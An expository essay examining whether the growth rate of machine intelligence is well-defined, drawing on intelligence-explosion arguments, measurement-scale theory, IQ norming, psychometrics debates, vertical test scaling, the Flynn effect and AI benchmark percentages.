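# Whether the growth rate of machine intelligence is a well-defined quantity

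## The claim that machine intelligence will grow explosively

The intelligence explosion, which many writers call the singularity hypothesis, is the claim that AI systems able to improve AI will cause a sustained, accelerating rise in machine intelligence, far beyond the human level. The claim is about both the level machine intelligence will reach and how fast it will get there. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, emphasized speed in a 2018 post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, where he wrote that the theory is "basically a claim about the growth rate of machine intelligence".

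A growth rate requires a quantity that grows, and the numbers measuring that quantity must contain enough information for "faster" to have a meaning. Populations and bank balances easily meet both conditions, but it is much less obvious that machine intelligence does.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

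The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the steps of the argument. A machine more intelligent than any human will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers calls AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human "AI+". "AI++" is AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The key premise of the explosion is that AI+ will lead to AI++.

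Up to the last step, this reasoning uses only the comparison "more intelligent than", which is not enough to produce an explosion. Suppose an endless sequence of machines scores 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, but none ever reaches 120. To get from AI+ to AI++, the improvements must add up to something large, and for an explosion they must also arrive quickly. Good already treats intelligence as a quantity that grows at some rate when he uses the words "explosion" and "far behind".

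Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems. For most of his discussion he supposes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value, though he also considers how to do without one.

### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

"Singularity" has meant many things. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress so fast that history seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the word in the 1980s and 1990s. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, including technology that speeds up its own development, a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, and literally infinite progress, which few if any people find plausible.

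In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses a definition from a 2012 volume edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. On this definition, a singularity hypothesis has three parts: a quantity, the claim that this quantity will go through a period of accelerating growth, and the claim that the growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

In the version of the claim that descends from Good, the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and it grows because the agents improve themselves. Thorstad notes that several commentators doubt whether "general intelligence" is a coherent concept. He grants the concept for the sake of argument because he mostly disputes the claims about its growth.

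Advocates expect the discontinuity to be enormous. At best, machines might become capable enough to copy every living person into digital form; at worst, they could render humanity extinct or powerless. Advocates disagree about how much intelligence this would take. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom Thorstad quotes, set a minimum of a hundred to a thousand times the human level. Chalmers's target is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These targets differ in kind as well as in size, because Loosemore and Goertzel multiply the human level by a number, while Chalmers compares one gap with another.

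### Shapes of growth

"Accelerating" is also ambiguous, because growth can be absolute or relative. Absolute growth is the change in a quantity per unit of time, and relative growth is that change as a fraction of the quantity's current size. In Thorstad's example, when intelligence goes from 1 unit to 2 and then to 4, its relative growth is constant, because it doubles each time, but the second absolute gain is twice the first. When it goes from 1 to 2 and then to 3, its absolute growth is constant, but its relative growth drops from 100% to 50%. People who quote growth rates usually mean relative growth.

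Three shapes of growth recur in this debate. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period. In hyperbolic growth, the modelled quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. For example, a quantity equal to 12 divided by the number of years left until that date is 2 with six years left and 12 with one year left, and has no finite value at the date itself.

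| Shape | Example | Absolute growth | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | constant: 1, 1, 1, 1 | falling: 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% |
| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | rising: 1, 2, 4, 8 | constant: 100% each time |
| Hyperbolic | 2, 2.4, 3, 4, 6, 12 | rising: 0.4, 0.6, 1, 2, 6 | rising: 20%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 100% |

When a quantity grows exponentially, its absolute growth rate increases while its relative growth rate stays constant, so two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether progress is speeding up.

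Sandberg discusses a single equation that covers all of these shapes:

X′ = gX^φ

In the equation X′ = gX^φ, X is the quantity, X′ is its rate of change, g is a positive constant, and the exponent φ expresses how strongly the quantity feeds its own growth. Growth is linear when φ = 0, because there is no feedback, and exponential when φ = 1. When φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity in a finite time. Dividing both sides by X shows why, since relative growth equals gX^(φ−1), which rises with X only when φ is greater than 1. When φ is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. With φ = ½, X can run through the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, where the steps get bigger while the percentage gains shrink.

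A fairly natural argument leads to a growth curve that goes to infinity. Chalmers quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the singularity, made in 1996 and later gave up. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that AI systems of human ability, running on those computers, take over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, then three months, and the infinite series of doublings fits within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. He also points out that physical limits would stop the process early. Sandberg defends such models more generally, arguing that a model can describe growth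 accurately for a time even though something outside it will intervene before growth becomes infinite.

Felten points out that exponential growth need not be explosive, since a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. By his figures, computing power grew about 60% a year for decades and improved roughly ten-billion-fold, yet he thinks this did not fundamentally change human existence. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years at one doubling every two years. For this reason, he says, most authors have in mind something faster than exponential growth. He cites a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18.

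The best-known hyperbolic forecast was about human population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his coauthors fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past world population and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), the population was then doubling about every 30 years, and the formula implied a doubling time of five years by 2016. Actual growth kept up with the formula until the 1990s and then fell behind. The population in 2026 was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Time magazine's report on the paper noted that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. Thorstad concludes from this that an explosion needs sustained growth, and that even a long period of very fast growth is poor evidence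 that the growth will last.

The population forecast could fail so clearly because a population is a count. Zero means no people, and "twice as many people" means the same thing to everyone who checks.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

Some sets of numbers don't work like counts. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) sorted scales into four types by how far one can change the numbers without losing what they record. The simplest, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts, and is irrelevant to growth. Temperature can illustrate the other three.

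Someone without a thermometer who ranks pans of water by touch can tell only that one pan is hotter than another. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 would record the ranking of three pans, but so would 5, 70 and 71. This is an ordinal scale. Its numbers show only which of two things has more of a quantity, so any monotone rescaling, which changes the numbers but keeps their order, works equally well. An ordinal scale can't show that one pan is 10 degrees hotter than another.

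The Celsius thermometer makes that statement possible because it gives an interval scale, on which differences can be compared but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the readings are 50, 68 and 86, so both steps are 18 degrees. Equal differences stay equal because converting between the two scales multiplies every reading by one constant and adds another.

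Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not preserve their ratios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* gives the standard example that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6. In kelvin, they are at roughly 333 and 303, a ratio of about 1.1. The kelvin ratio is the meaningful one because the kelvin scale starts at absolute zero. A scale with a true zero is called a ratio scale, and on it "twice as much" and "10% a year" have a meaning. Ratio scales for the same quantity can differ only in the size of their units, which does not affect ratios. For example, 600 K is twice 300 K, and on the Rankine scale, which also starts at absolute zero but has smaller degrees, the same temperatures are 1,080 and 540.

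Stevens offers a quick way to tell the types of scale apart. If one can add a constant to every score and the scale still serves its purpose, it is not a ratio scale. If one can square or cube every score and it still serves its purpose, it is not even an interval scale.

Some physicists rejected the scheme's premise that ranking alone counts as measurement. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its modern users ignore objections as old as the scheme itself. These disputes don't affect the part that matters for growth. If a statement is true in one set of numbers and false in another that records the same facts equally well, it is a statement about the choice of numbers. A percentage growth rate therefore requires a ratio scale, and a comparison of absolute gains requires at least an interval scale. With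 only a ranking, even the claim that growth is "speeding up" is hard to justify.

Stevens wrote that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and that they don't need to define zero intelligence. He reasoned that the amount of a human attribute is usually large compared with the differences between people. Everyday temperatures also vary little compared with their distance from absolute zero, so weather forecasters don't need to consider it.

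That reason concerns people, and it does not obviously carry over to machines that start far below the human level and are supposed to end far above it. Loosemore and Goertzel's hundredfold or thousandfold target makes no sense without a zero point on the scale. Chalmers's comparison with the mouse requires only the sizes of two gaps, but a ranking does not supply those either.

The choice of numbers can also change the shape of the growth curve. Sandberg describes a simple case, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises linearly. Because people notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it, the machines' apparent intelligence rises exponentially. They seem to make no progress for a long time, then quickly surpass people. Sandberg can call the underlying growth linear because he has stipulated a scale on which it is. Outside a model,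 someone has to find that scale. What one can say about the growth of machine intelligence therefore depends on which of the three scales, if any, can be used to measure it.

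## Which growth claims survive a change of scale

One way to test a growth claim is to replace its numbers with others that record the same facts and check whether the claim still holds. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) uses this test to define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if it stays true, or stays false, under every rescaling that the scale allows. If we know only which machines are more intelligent than others, the scale allows every rescaling that keeps their order, and very few claims about the speed of growth survive.

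### Any rising history can become any other

Suppose the best AI system scores 1 in the first year and gains one point in each of the next four years. The table shows these scores and three rescalings.

| Year | Score x | √x | 2^x | 1/(6 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 32 | 1 |

All four columns score the same five systems and rank them in the same order. The original scores rise by the same amount each year. Their square roots rise more slowly each year, with gains that shrink from 0.41 to 0.24. The powers of 2 double every year. In the last column, relative growth climbs from 25% to 100% a year, and if the original score keeps rising at the same pace, the rescaled score grows without bound as year 6 approaches.

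A little calculus shows why this happens. Let x(t) be the score at time t, and let y = f(x(t)) be the rescaled score, where f is a smooth function whose slope f′ is always positive. The new rate of progress is y′ = f′(x)x′, and differentiating again gives the new acceleration:

y″ = f″(x)(x′)² + f′(x)x″

The second term is the old acceleration x″ multiplied by a positive number, so it has the same sign as x″. The first term comes from the curvature of f, and is positive where f gets steeper and negative where f flattens out. In the table, x′ is 1 and x″ is 0, so the acceleration on the new scale comes entirely from the first term.

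A nonlinear rescaling can also reverse the sign of a score's acceleration. Suppose a score x is rising by 2 points a year, but that pace is falling by 1 point a year every year. If the rescaled score is y = f(x), with f increasing, then y″ = 4f″ − f′. For f = e^x, f″ equals f′, so y″ is 3f′, which is positive, and the slowdown becomes a speed-up. In general, y″ is positive whenever f″/f′ is greater than −x″/(x′)², and an ordinal scale puts no limit on f″/f′ in either direction.

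An order-preserving rescaling can turn any continuous history that rises without a pause into any other rising curve z(t) over the same period. Each score in the history belongs to exactly one date, so one can replace the score with the value of z on that date. Later dates have both higher scores and higher values of z, so this preserves the order of the scores. The rescaling doesn't need a neat formula. In an example from *Basic Measurement Theory*, the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 become −5, 5, 289 and 993. If these were yearly scores, equal steps of 2 would become steps of 10, 284 and 704.

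Felten describes the most familiar case in *Singularity Skepticism 3*, another 2018 post on the Princeton blog. Exponentiating a measure that grows linearly gives one that grows exponentially, and taking logarithms does the reverse, so anything that is improving has measures of both kinds. A reader named Sami Liedes went further in the comments, arguing that if we can only rank intelligences by quality, any numbers we assign to them are arbitrary, and growth in those numbers is no evidence of a general trend. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that many AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a recognition system gets wrong.

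An error rate records more than a ranking, but it does not establish how fast ability grows. If the error rate on a set of images falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5% in successive years, errors halve each year. Over the same period, the share of correct answers rises by 5 points and then by 2.5, while the number of images per error doubles from 10 to 20 to 40. Felten's reply therefore works for claims about errors, but it does not answer Liedes's objection to claims about how fast the underlying ability grows.

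Any rescaling must give the same new score to systems that had the same old score. Suppose one company's systems score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive years, while a rival's score 1, 3 and 5. Under 2^x the first company's scores become 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the rival's become 2, 8 and 32. The rival still covers in two years what took the first company four. Rescaling by f multiplies the speed of progress at score x by f′(x), which is the same for both companies at any given score and so cancels in the ratio of their speeds. A speed-up in calendar time therefore survives even on an ordinal scale.

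### What each type of scale permits

Each type of scale allows certain rescalings, and a growth claim is meaningful on that scale if none of these rescalings changes whether the claim is true. In the table, a and b are constants, a is positive, and b is also positive on the log-interval scale.

| Scale | Allowed rescalings | Growth claims that survive | Growth claims that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
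| Ordinal | any that keep the order | which system is ahead; when a system passed a given level | whether progress is speeding up |
| Interval | ax + b | acceleration; ratios of slopes | percentage growth |
| Log-interval | ax^b | whether growth is exponential; whether percentage growth is rising | the percentage itself; doubling times; absolute acceleration |
| Ratio | ax | percentage growth; doubling times; acceleration | gains as bare numbers without a unit |

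If intelligence is measured only on an ordinal scale, the dates when machines reached each level can't show that progress accelerated. Suppose machines took eight years to get from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee, and two years from there to the level of a person. Rescaling intelligence doesn't change either duration. But average progress was faster in the second period only if the second gap was more than a quarter as large as the first, and an ordinal scale ranks the levels without measuring the gaps between them.

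The claim that growth is speeding up requires somewhat less than a full interval scale. It can be made on what Suppes and Zinnes call a hyperordinal scale, which records the order of the scores and also which of two gaps between scores is larger. On such a scale, 1, 2, 4 and 8 can be replaced with 1, 2, 5 and 15, because every comparison between gaps has the same result. If these are yearly scores, each year's gain is bigger than the last in both versions. The scale doesn't determine how much bigger, since the gains are 1, 2 and 4 in one version and 1, 3 and 10 in the other. Chalmers's comparison of superhuman AI with the mouse also requires only a hyperordinal scale.

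Enough comparisons of which gaps between items are larger come close to producing an interval scale. If three items are scored 1, 1.5 and 3, and the first two scores are kept, the third can be anything above 2, because the second gap will still be larger than the first. With 20 or more items, and no gap wildly out of proportion to the others, the scores can change much less.

On an interval scale, every allowed rescaling multiplies slopes and accelerations by the same positive constant, so the sign of an acceleration and the ratio of two slopes don't change.

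Percentage growth isn't well defined on an interval scale, because the zero point is arbitrary. The scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grow by 100% a year. Adding 100 to each changes the growth rates to about 1%, 2%, 4% and 7%, which looks like the start of an explosion. Subtracting 0.5 from each original score makes growth fall from 200% to 107%. So on an interval scale we can't even tell whether relative growth is rising or falling. But the yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8 in all three versions, so we can say that the gains grow exponentially, though not that the level does.

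On a ratio scale, changing the unit multiplies a quantity and its rate of change by the same constant, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. In the growth equation X′ = gX^φ, a new unit can change g but not φ, the exponent that determines whether growth is linear, exponential or hyperbolic.

**Log-interval scales.** *Measurement and Meaning in Biology* (Houle, Pélabon and colleagues, 2011) lists the log-interval scale, which Stevens's 1946 scheme left out. On this scale, one may raise every value to a power as well as change the unit. (*Measurement in Science* credits Stevens with adding logarithmic interval scales in 1959.) The 2011 paper's biological example is body size, which could mean length or volume. If an animal keeps its shape while its length grows 10% a year, its volume grows 33% a year. Growth is exponential either way, but "size" has no single growth rate.

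Raising a quantity to the power b multiplies its relative growth rate by b, so a constant rate stays constant and a rising one keeps rising. The exponent φ becomes 1 + (φ − 1)/b, so it can't cross 1, the dividing line between growth that is slower and faster than exponential. Absolute acceleration, however, can disappear. The steps in 1, 4, 9, 16 get bigger, but the square roots 1, 2, 3, 4 rise evenly. An interval scale and a log-interval scale therefore support different claims, and neither is better in every respect.

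One can't tell the type of a scale from its numbers alone. Houle and colleagues stress that the same data can belong to different scale types depending on the question. The height of a jump in centimetres is on a ratio scale as a length. As a measure of athletic ability, it may only give a ranking, so a jump twice as high need not mean twice the ability. Published research sometimes gets this wrong. Houle and colleagues cite a study that reported a negative correlation between climate and variation in the numbers of caribou and musk ox on Greenland. Other researchers later showed that changing the units of abundance could reverse the correlation.

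### Growth that reaches infinity

In the mathematical paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) concludes that whether runaway growth is faster than exponential often depends on the measure used, while whether it reaches infinity in a finite time depends on the measure much less.

Let A be a measure of an AI system's ability, and suppose that its rate of growth depends only on its current level, so that A′ = r(A) for some positive function r. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/r(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to climb through every finite level:

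t* = ∫ dA/r(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, A goes to infinity at time t*. Ord calls this singular growth, and hyperbolic growth is one example. If the integral is infinite, A stays finite at all finite times, though it may still grow faster than every exponential. For example, if A′ = A log A and A starts above 1, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows doubly exponentially.

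Now let a second observer use B = log A instead. The two observers describe the same machines as follows.

| Growth of A | What A does | What log A does |
|---|---|---|
| A′ = A | grows exponentially | grows linearly |
| A′ = A log A | grows faster than exponentially | grows exponentially |
| A′ = A² | goes to infinity at t* | goes to infinity at t* |

The observers disagree about the first two rows but agree about the third, including the date. They agree because rescaling stretches each small step and the speed at that step by the same factor, so each step takes the same time as before and the total time doesn't change. And if A grows without bound, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" when growth without bound in either one implies growth without bound in the other. If one measure has singular growth, then every measure similar to it does too.

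The claim that progress passes every level on the scale before a single date is close to an ordinal one. Rescaling never changes the dates at which progress passes each level, and the claim's only other assumption is that the scale has no top.

Ord gets a similar result for progress in separate steps, which is more realistic when each generation of AI has to design and train the next. For ability to reach infinity in finite time, the durations of the generations must add up to a finite total, and ability must grow without bound. The first condition depends only on timing. The second is very weak. A gain of 1/n in the nth generation is enough, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually exceeds any number. If the generations last half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, even these shrinking gains reach infinity within a year. If no generation can be shorter than, say, a day, no finite gains,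 however large, can reach infinity in finite time. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and so takes the default to be growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

Whether the integral is finite survives rescaling, but it is hard to observe because it depends on the whole climb to infinity, and data only ever cover a finite part of that climb. Ord imagines a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would be finite at every date, even though its first months look like the beginning of hyperbolic growth. An observer who used the measure's logarithm would see only a quadratic curve, 0.05t². Even with years of data, neither observer could tell whether the growth was singular, because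 a later change in the pattern could still produce a singularity or a standstill.

Like Sandberg, Ord treats models with a singularity as descriptions of a limited stretch of growth, and doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite.

### When infinity means a perfect score

The condition that the measures be similar is essential. In the first table, 1/(6 − x) goes to infinity when the original score reaches 6, an ordinary value. Ord gives a case that could arise in practice. Engineers often measure a machine by its mean time between failures, the average time it runs before making a mistake. Another measure is its reliability, the percentage of tasks it gets right.

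Suppose a system does one task after another, each with the same chance of success. At 90% reliability, its first failure comes on average at the tenth task. If reliability then rises by two percentage points a year, that average goes from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 tasks, and becomes infinite in the sixth year, when reliability reaches 100%. (These are the numbers in the last column of the first table, multiplied by 50.) An infinite average means only that the system never fails, which may be hard to achieve but is not paradoxical.

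Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe the infinite time between failures. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, which results from how the equations label points and disappears with a better choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre of the black hole is an essential singularity, which no change of coordinates can remove. The infinite time between failures is a coordinate singularity, since it disappears when one switches to reliability.

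Whether a measure goes to infinity can also depend on its breadth. A measure of open-ended progress in a single domain may go to infinity while one that covers many domains stays finite. In that case, t* is only the date when the problems of that single domain are effectively solved.

The distinction is harder to apply to intelligence than Ord's example suggests, because on a purely ordinal scale every singularity is removable. Replacing a positive score A with A/(1 + A) keeps the order, but the new score approaches 1 as A goes to infinity. Changing coordinates can't remove the singularity at the centre of a black hole in this way, because the curvature of spacetime there grows without limit in any coordinates. Reliability also has a clear maximum, but for general intelligence one would first have to know whether there is a highest possible level. Ord includes the limits of intelligence itself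 among the possible ceilings, noting that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge and could still lose an unbalanced game. If there is such a ceiling, a measure that becomes infinite there describes a machine that can improve no further.

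## IQ, school tests and benchmark percentages

IQ, the best-known number for intelligence, began as a ratio. Early testers divided a child's mental age, the age at which the average child does equally well on the test, by the child's actual age, and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as the average fifteen-year-old had an IQ of 150. The formula fails for adults, because the average forty-year-old doesn't do twice as well as the average twenty-year-old, and modern tests no longer use it.

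### From a rank to an IQ score

A modern IQ score starts as a raw score, usually a number of points for right answers. The publisher first gives the test to a large sample of people in each age group, which lets testers convert any raw score into a rank. They then find the point on a normal curve, the bell-shaped curve of statistics, that has the same share of the population below it. If z is the distance of that point from the average, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), then

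IQ = 100 + 15z

Someone who outscores 84% of people is one standard deviation above average and has an IQ of 115. Outscoring 98% gives about 130, and outscoring 99.9% gives about 145.

Someone with an IQ of 150 outscores all but about one person in 2,300. That does not make them 50% smarter than average, because the scale's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions, like the zero of the Celsius scale. On a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, which some school tests use, the same person would score 833, or 67% above average.

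Equal gaps in IQ are equal by convention too. Suppose people who outscore 50%, 84% and 98% of the population answer 30, 40 and 45 questions correctly. Their IQs are 100, 115 and 130, so a gap of ten answers and a gap of five both become 15 points. Moving from 100 to 115 passes 34% of the population, while moving from 130 to 145 passes only 2%. The steps are equal because testers chose the normal curve, and the same ranks would fit a curve of any other shape.

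The procedure also stops giving finite scores where the intelligence explosion is supposed to begin. Among 8.3 billion people, the top scorer would have an IQ of about 195. A machine that outscored everyone would have 100% of people below it, and the normal curve reaches 100% only at infinity. As with Ord's machine that never fails, the infinite score only means that the result is perfect, in this case that the machine outscored every human.

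### Michell's charge against psychometrics

Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, did not think he was measuring a quantity. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) reports that Binet said the scale only classified people within a hierarchy of intellectual qualities.

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, thinks later psychologists assumed the quantity existed without checking. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he called psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, pathological because psychometricians had accepted this hypothesis without seriously testing it and then ignored that failure. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he attributed this partly to psychologists' wish for scientific standing and research money. He also blamed Stevens's definition of measurement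 as assigning numerals to things according to rules, under which anyone with a rule for assigning numbers is measuring.

Michell says that psychologists have theories about why one question is harder than another, but none about what would make a question require exactly twice the ability.

In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) accept the charge that older test theory doesn't test whether ability is a quantity. That theory defines a person's true score as an average over imaginary repetitions of the test, so it fits any data. They reject the charge for item response theory, a family of models that estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together. These models predict patterns of answers, and researchers regularly discard models that don't fit. Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede that this never tests the assumption of quantity by itself, since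 a bad fit could also mean that the questions draw on several abilities or that the assumed curve relating ability to success has the wrong shape. But they argue that scientists never test hypotheses one at a time.

Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that he was criticizing psychometricians, not their models. His 2008 paper adds that a good fit is weak evidence, because test-makers throw out the questions that fit badly. It also describes a paradox: the models can measure ability only if people's answers contain some error, because they infer the sizes of the gaps between people from assumptions about error. If nobody ever slipped or guessed, people would correctly answer every question up to their level and none above it, and the results would only rank them.

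We can test for more than order. Suppose the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. Let Ann, Ben and Cara have abilities A, B and C, and let three questions have difficulties x, y and z. If Ann does at least as well on question y as Ben does on x, then A − y ≥ B − x. If Ben does at least as well on z as Cara does on y, then B − z ≥ C − y. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling B and y gives A − z ≥ C − x, so Ann must do at least as well on z as Cara does on x. Ranking the people and the questions doesn't guarantee this. Psychologists call the condition double cancellation, and it is one of an endless series. In 2008, Michell wrote that nobody had worked out the necessary tests beyond triple cancellation.

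Psychometricians correctly point out that science includes many quantities nobody observes directly, and Michell has not shown that ability isn't one. But claims about growth face a problem however that dispute is settled, because both sides accept that the equal intervals of a fitted model depend on an assumed curve, and that the fit does not test this assumption separately.

### Linking tests for different school years

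Schools face this problem when they measure how fast children learn. Eight-year-olds and twelve-year-olds can't sensibly take the same test, so test companies put some shared questions into the tests for neighbouring school years and use them to place all the tests on one scale. This method, called vertical scaling, is the closest human precedent for tracking AI models across a series of increasingly hard benchmarks.

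*Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012) notes that a simple count of right answers is not an interval scale when questions differ in difficulty, and that percentiles and grade equivalents are not interval scales either. A grade equivalent is the school year in which the average pupil gets a given score. On this scale the average pupil gains exactly one unit a year by definition, so typical growth can never slow down.

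Briggs, Weeks and Wiley (2008), in *Vertical Scaling in Value-Added Models for Student Learning*, put the same Colorado reading tests on eight scales. Each grade had about 55,700 pupils. The researchers varied three technical choices: whether to give more weight to questions that better separate strong from weak readers, whether to fit each test separately or partly together with others, and how to estimate a pupil's score. They considered every combination defensible. The table shows average yearly gains on four of the scales for pupils who were in grade 3 in 2003. The gains are in logits, a unit based on the logarithm of the odds of a right answer.

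| Scale | Grade 3 to 4 | Grade 4 to 5 | Grade 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, separate fitting | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Equal weights, partly joint fitting | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Unequal weights, separate fitting | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Unequal weights, partly joint fitting | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

On every scale, the pupils' progress slows after the first year. After the second year, it slows by about a quarter on the first scale and about 40% on the third, but holds steady on the second. Across all eight scales, average growth from grade 3 to grade 5 ranged from 0.27 to 0.45 logits a year. Dividing the gains by the spread of scores reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate them.

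The choice of scale also affected which pupils appeared to grow most. On one scale, pupils who started behind tended strongly to catch up, with a correlation of −0.84 between starting level and growth. On another, there was almost no relationship, with a correlation of 0.04. The choice also affected how many of the 941 schools counted as above average in grade 4, with 271 on one scale and 207 on another.

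The choice of shared questions can change the measured growth. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* used data from i-Ready, a commercial maths test, for grades 3 to 7, and found that growth looked much larger when the shared questions came from the upper grade's test than when they came from the lower grade's.

The methods work well when their assumptions are true. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs simulated pupils whose average ability rose by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 logits in successive years, and an item response model recovered gains of 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. But the same kind of model had generated the pupils' answers. Nobody can check the estimates for real children this way, because their true gains are unknown. Even in simulation, Louis Thurstone's 1925 method measured a gap of 0.8 logits as 0.34 of its own units.

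Different scaling methods agree more readily on the direction of change. *A comparison of developmental scales based on Thurstone methods* (1998) reported that when North Carolina's maths tests were scaled by several methods, every method showed average performance improving from grade 3 to grade 8.

### The Flynn effect

Average IQ is 100 by definition, so it can't rise. It appears to rise when people take an old test and are scored against the population of that time. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn compared results on older and newer versions of American tests and found that the average had risen by almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, about three points a decade. He also found large gains in other countries, and the rise is now called the Flynn effect.

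The rise in IQ scores is probably the best historical test case for the statement "intelligence is growing". People certainly got better at the tests. The steady rate of three points a decade is harder to interpret, because it expresses each gain in standard deviations of an earlier population's scores. The rate also depends on the kind of question. *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek, put the rise at about four points a decade for fluid reasoning, such as completing abstract patterns, and about two for acquired knowledge.

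The trend leads to odd conclusions if read literally. If it had also held for the century before 1932, the average American of 1832 would have scored about 56 by the standards of 1978, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn raised a similar problem in *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987). Young Dutch men had gained about 20 points in thirty years. On a normal curve, a shift of that size multiplies the share of people scoring above 150 by more than fifty, but Flynn found no sign of the cultural renaissance that so many more geniuses should have produced. He concluded that the tests measured something only weakly connected with intelligence.

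*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), by Jelte Wicherts and colleagues, supports part of that conclusion. Their statistical analysis of five data sets found that a rise in the underlying abilities could not fully account for the gains. People of equal ability from different generations could get different scores, perhaps because later generations had more practice with such puzzles. AI developers give their models far more deliberate practice on test-like problems than any school gave its pupils, so the models' rising scores may also overstate their gains in ability.

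### Benchmark percentages

An AI benchmark is usually a set of tasks, and the score is the percentage a model completes. The score is on a ratio scale as a count of tasks, but as a measure of ability it has a floor and a ceiling. Models too weak for the easiest task all score 0%, and models strong enough for the hardest all score 100%, however much they differ in ability. Guessing raises the floor, to 25% when each question has four options, and wrong answer keys can lower the ceiling. Between the two, how fast the score rises with ability depends on the difficulty of the tasks the designers chose. If many tasks have nearly the same difficulty, a small improvement in the models produces a big jump in the score.

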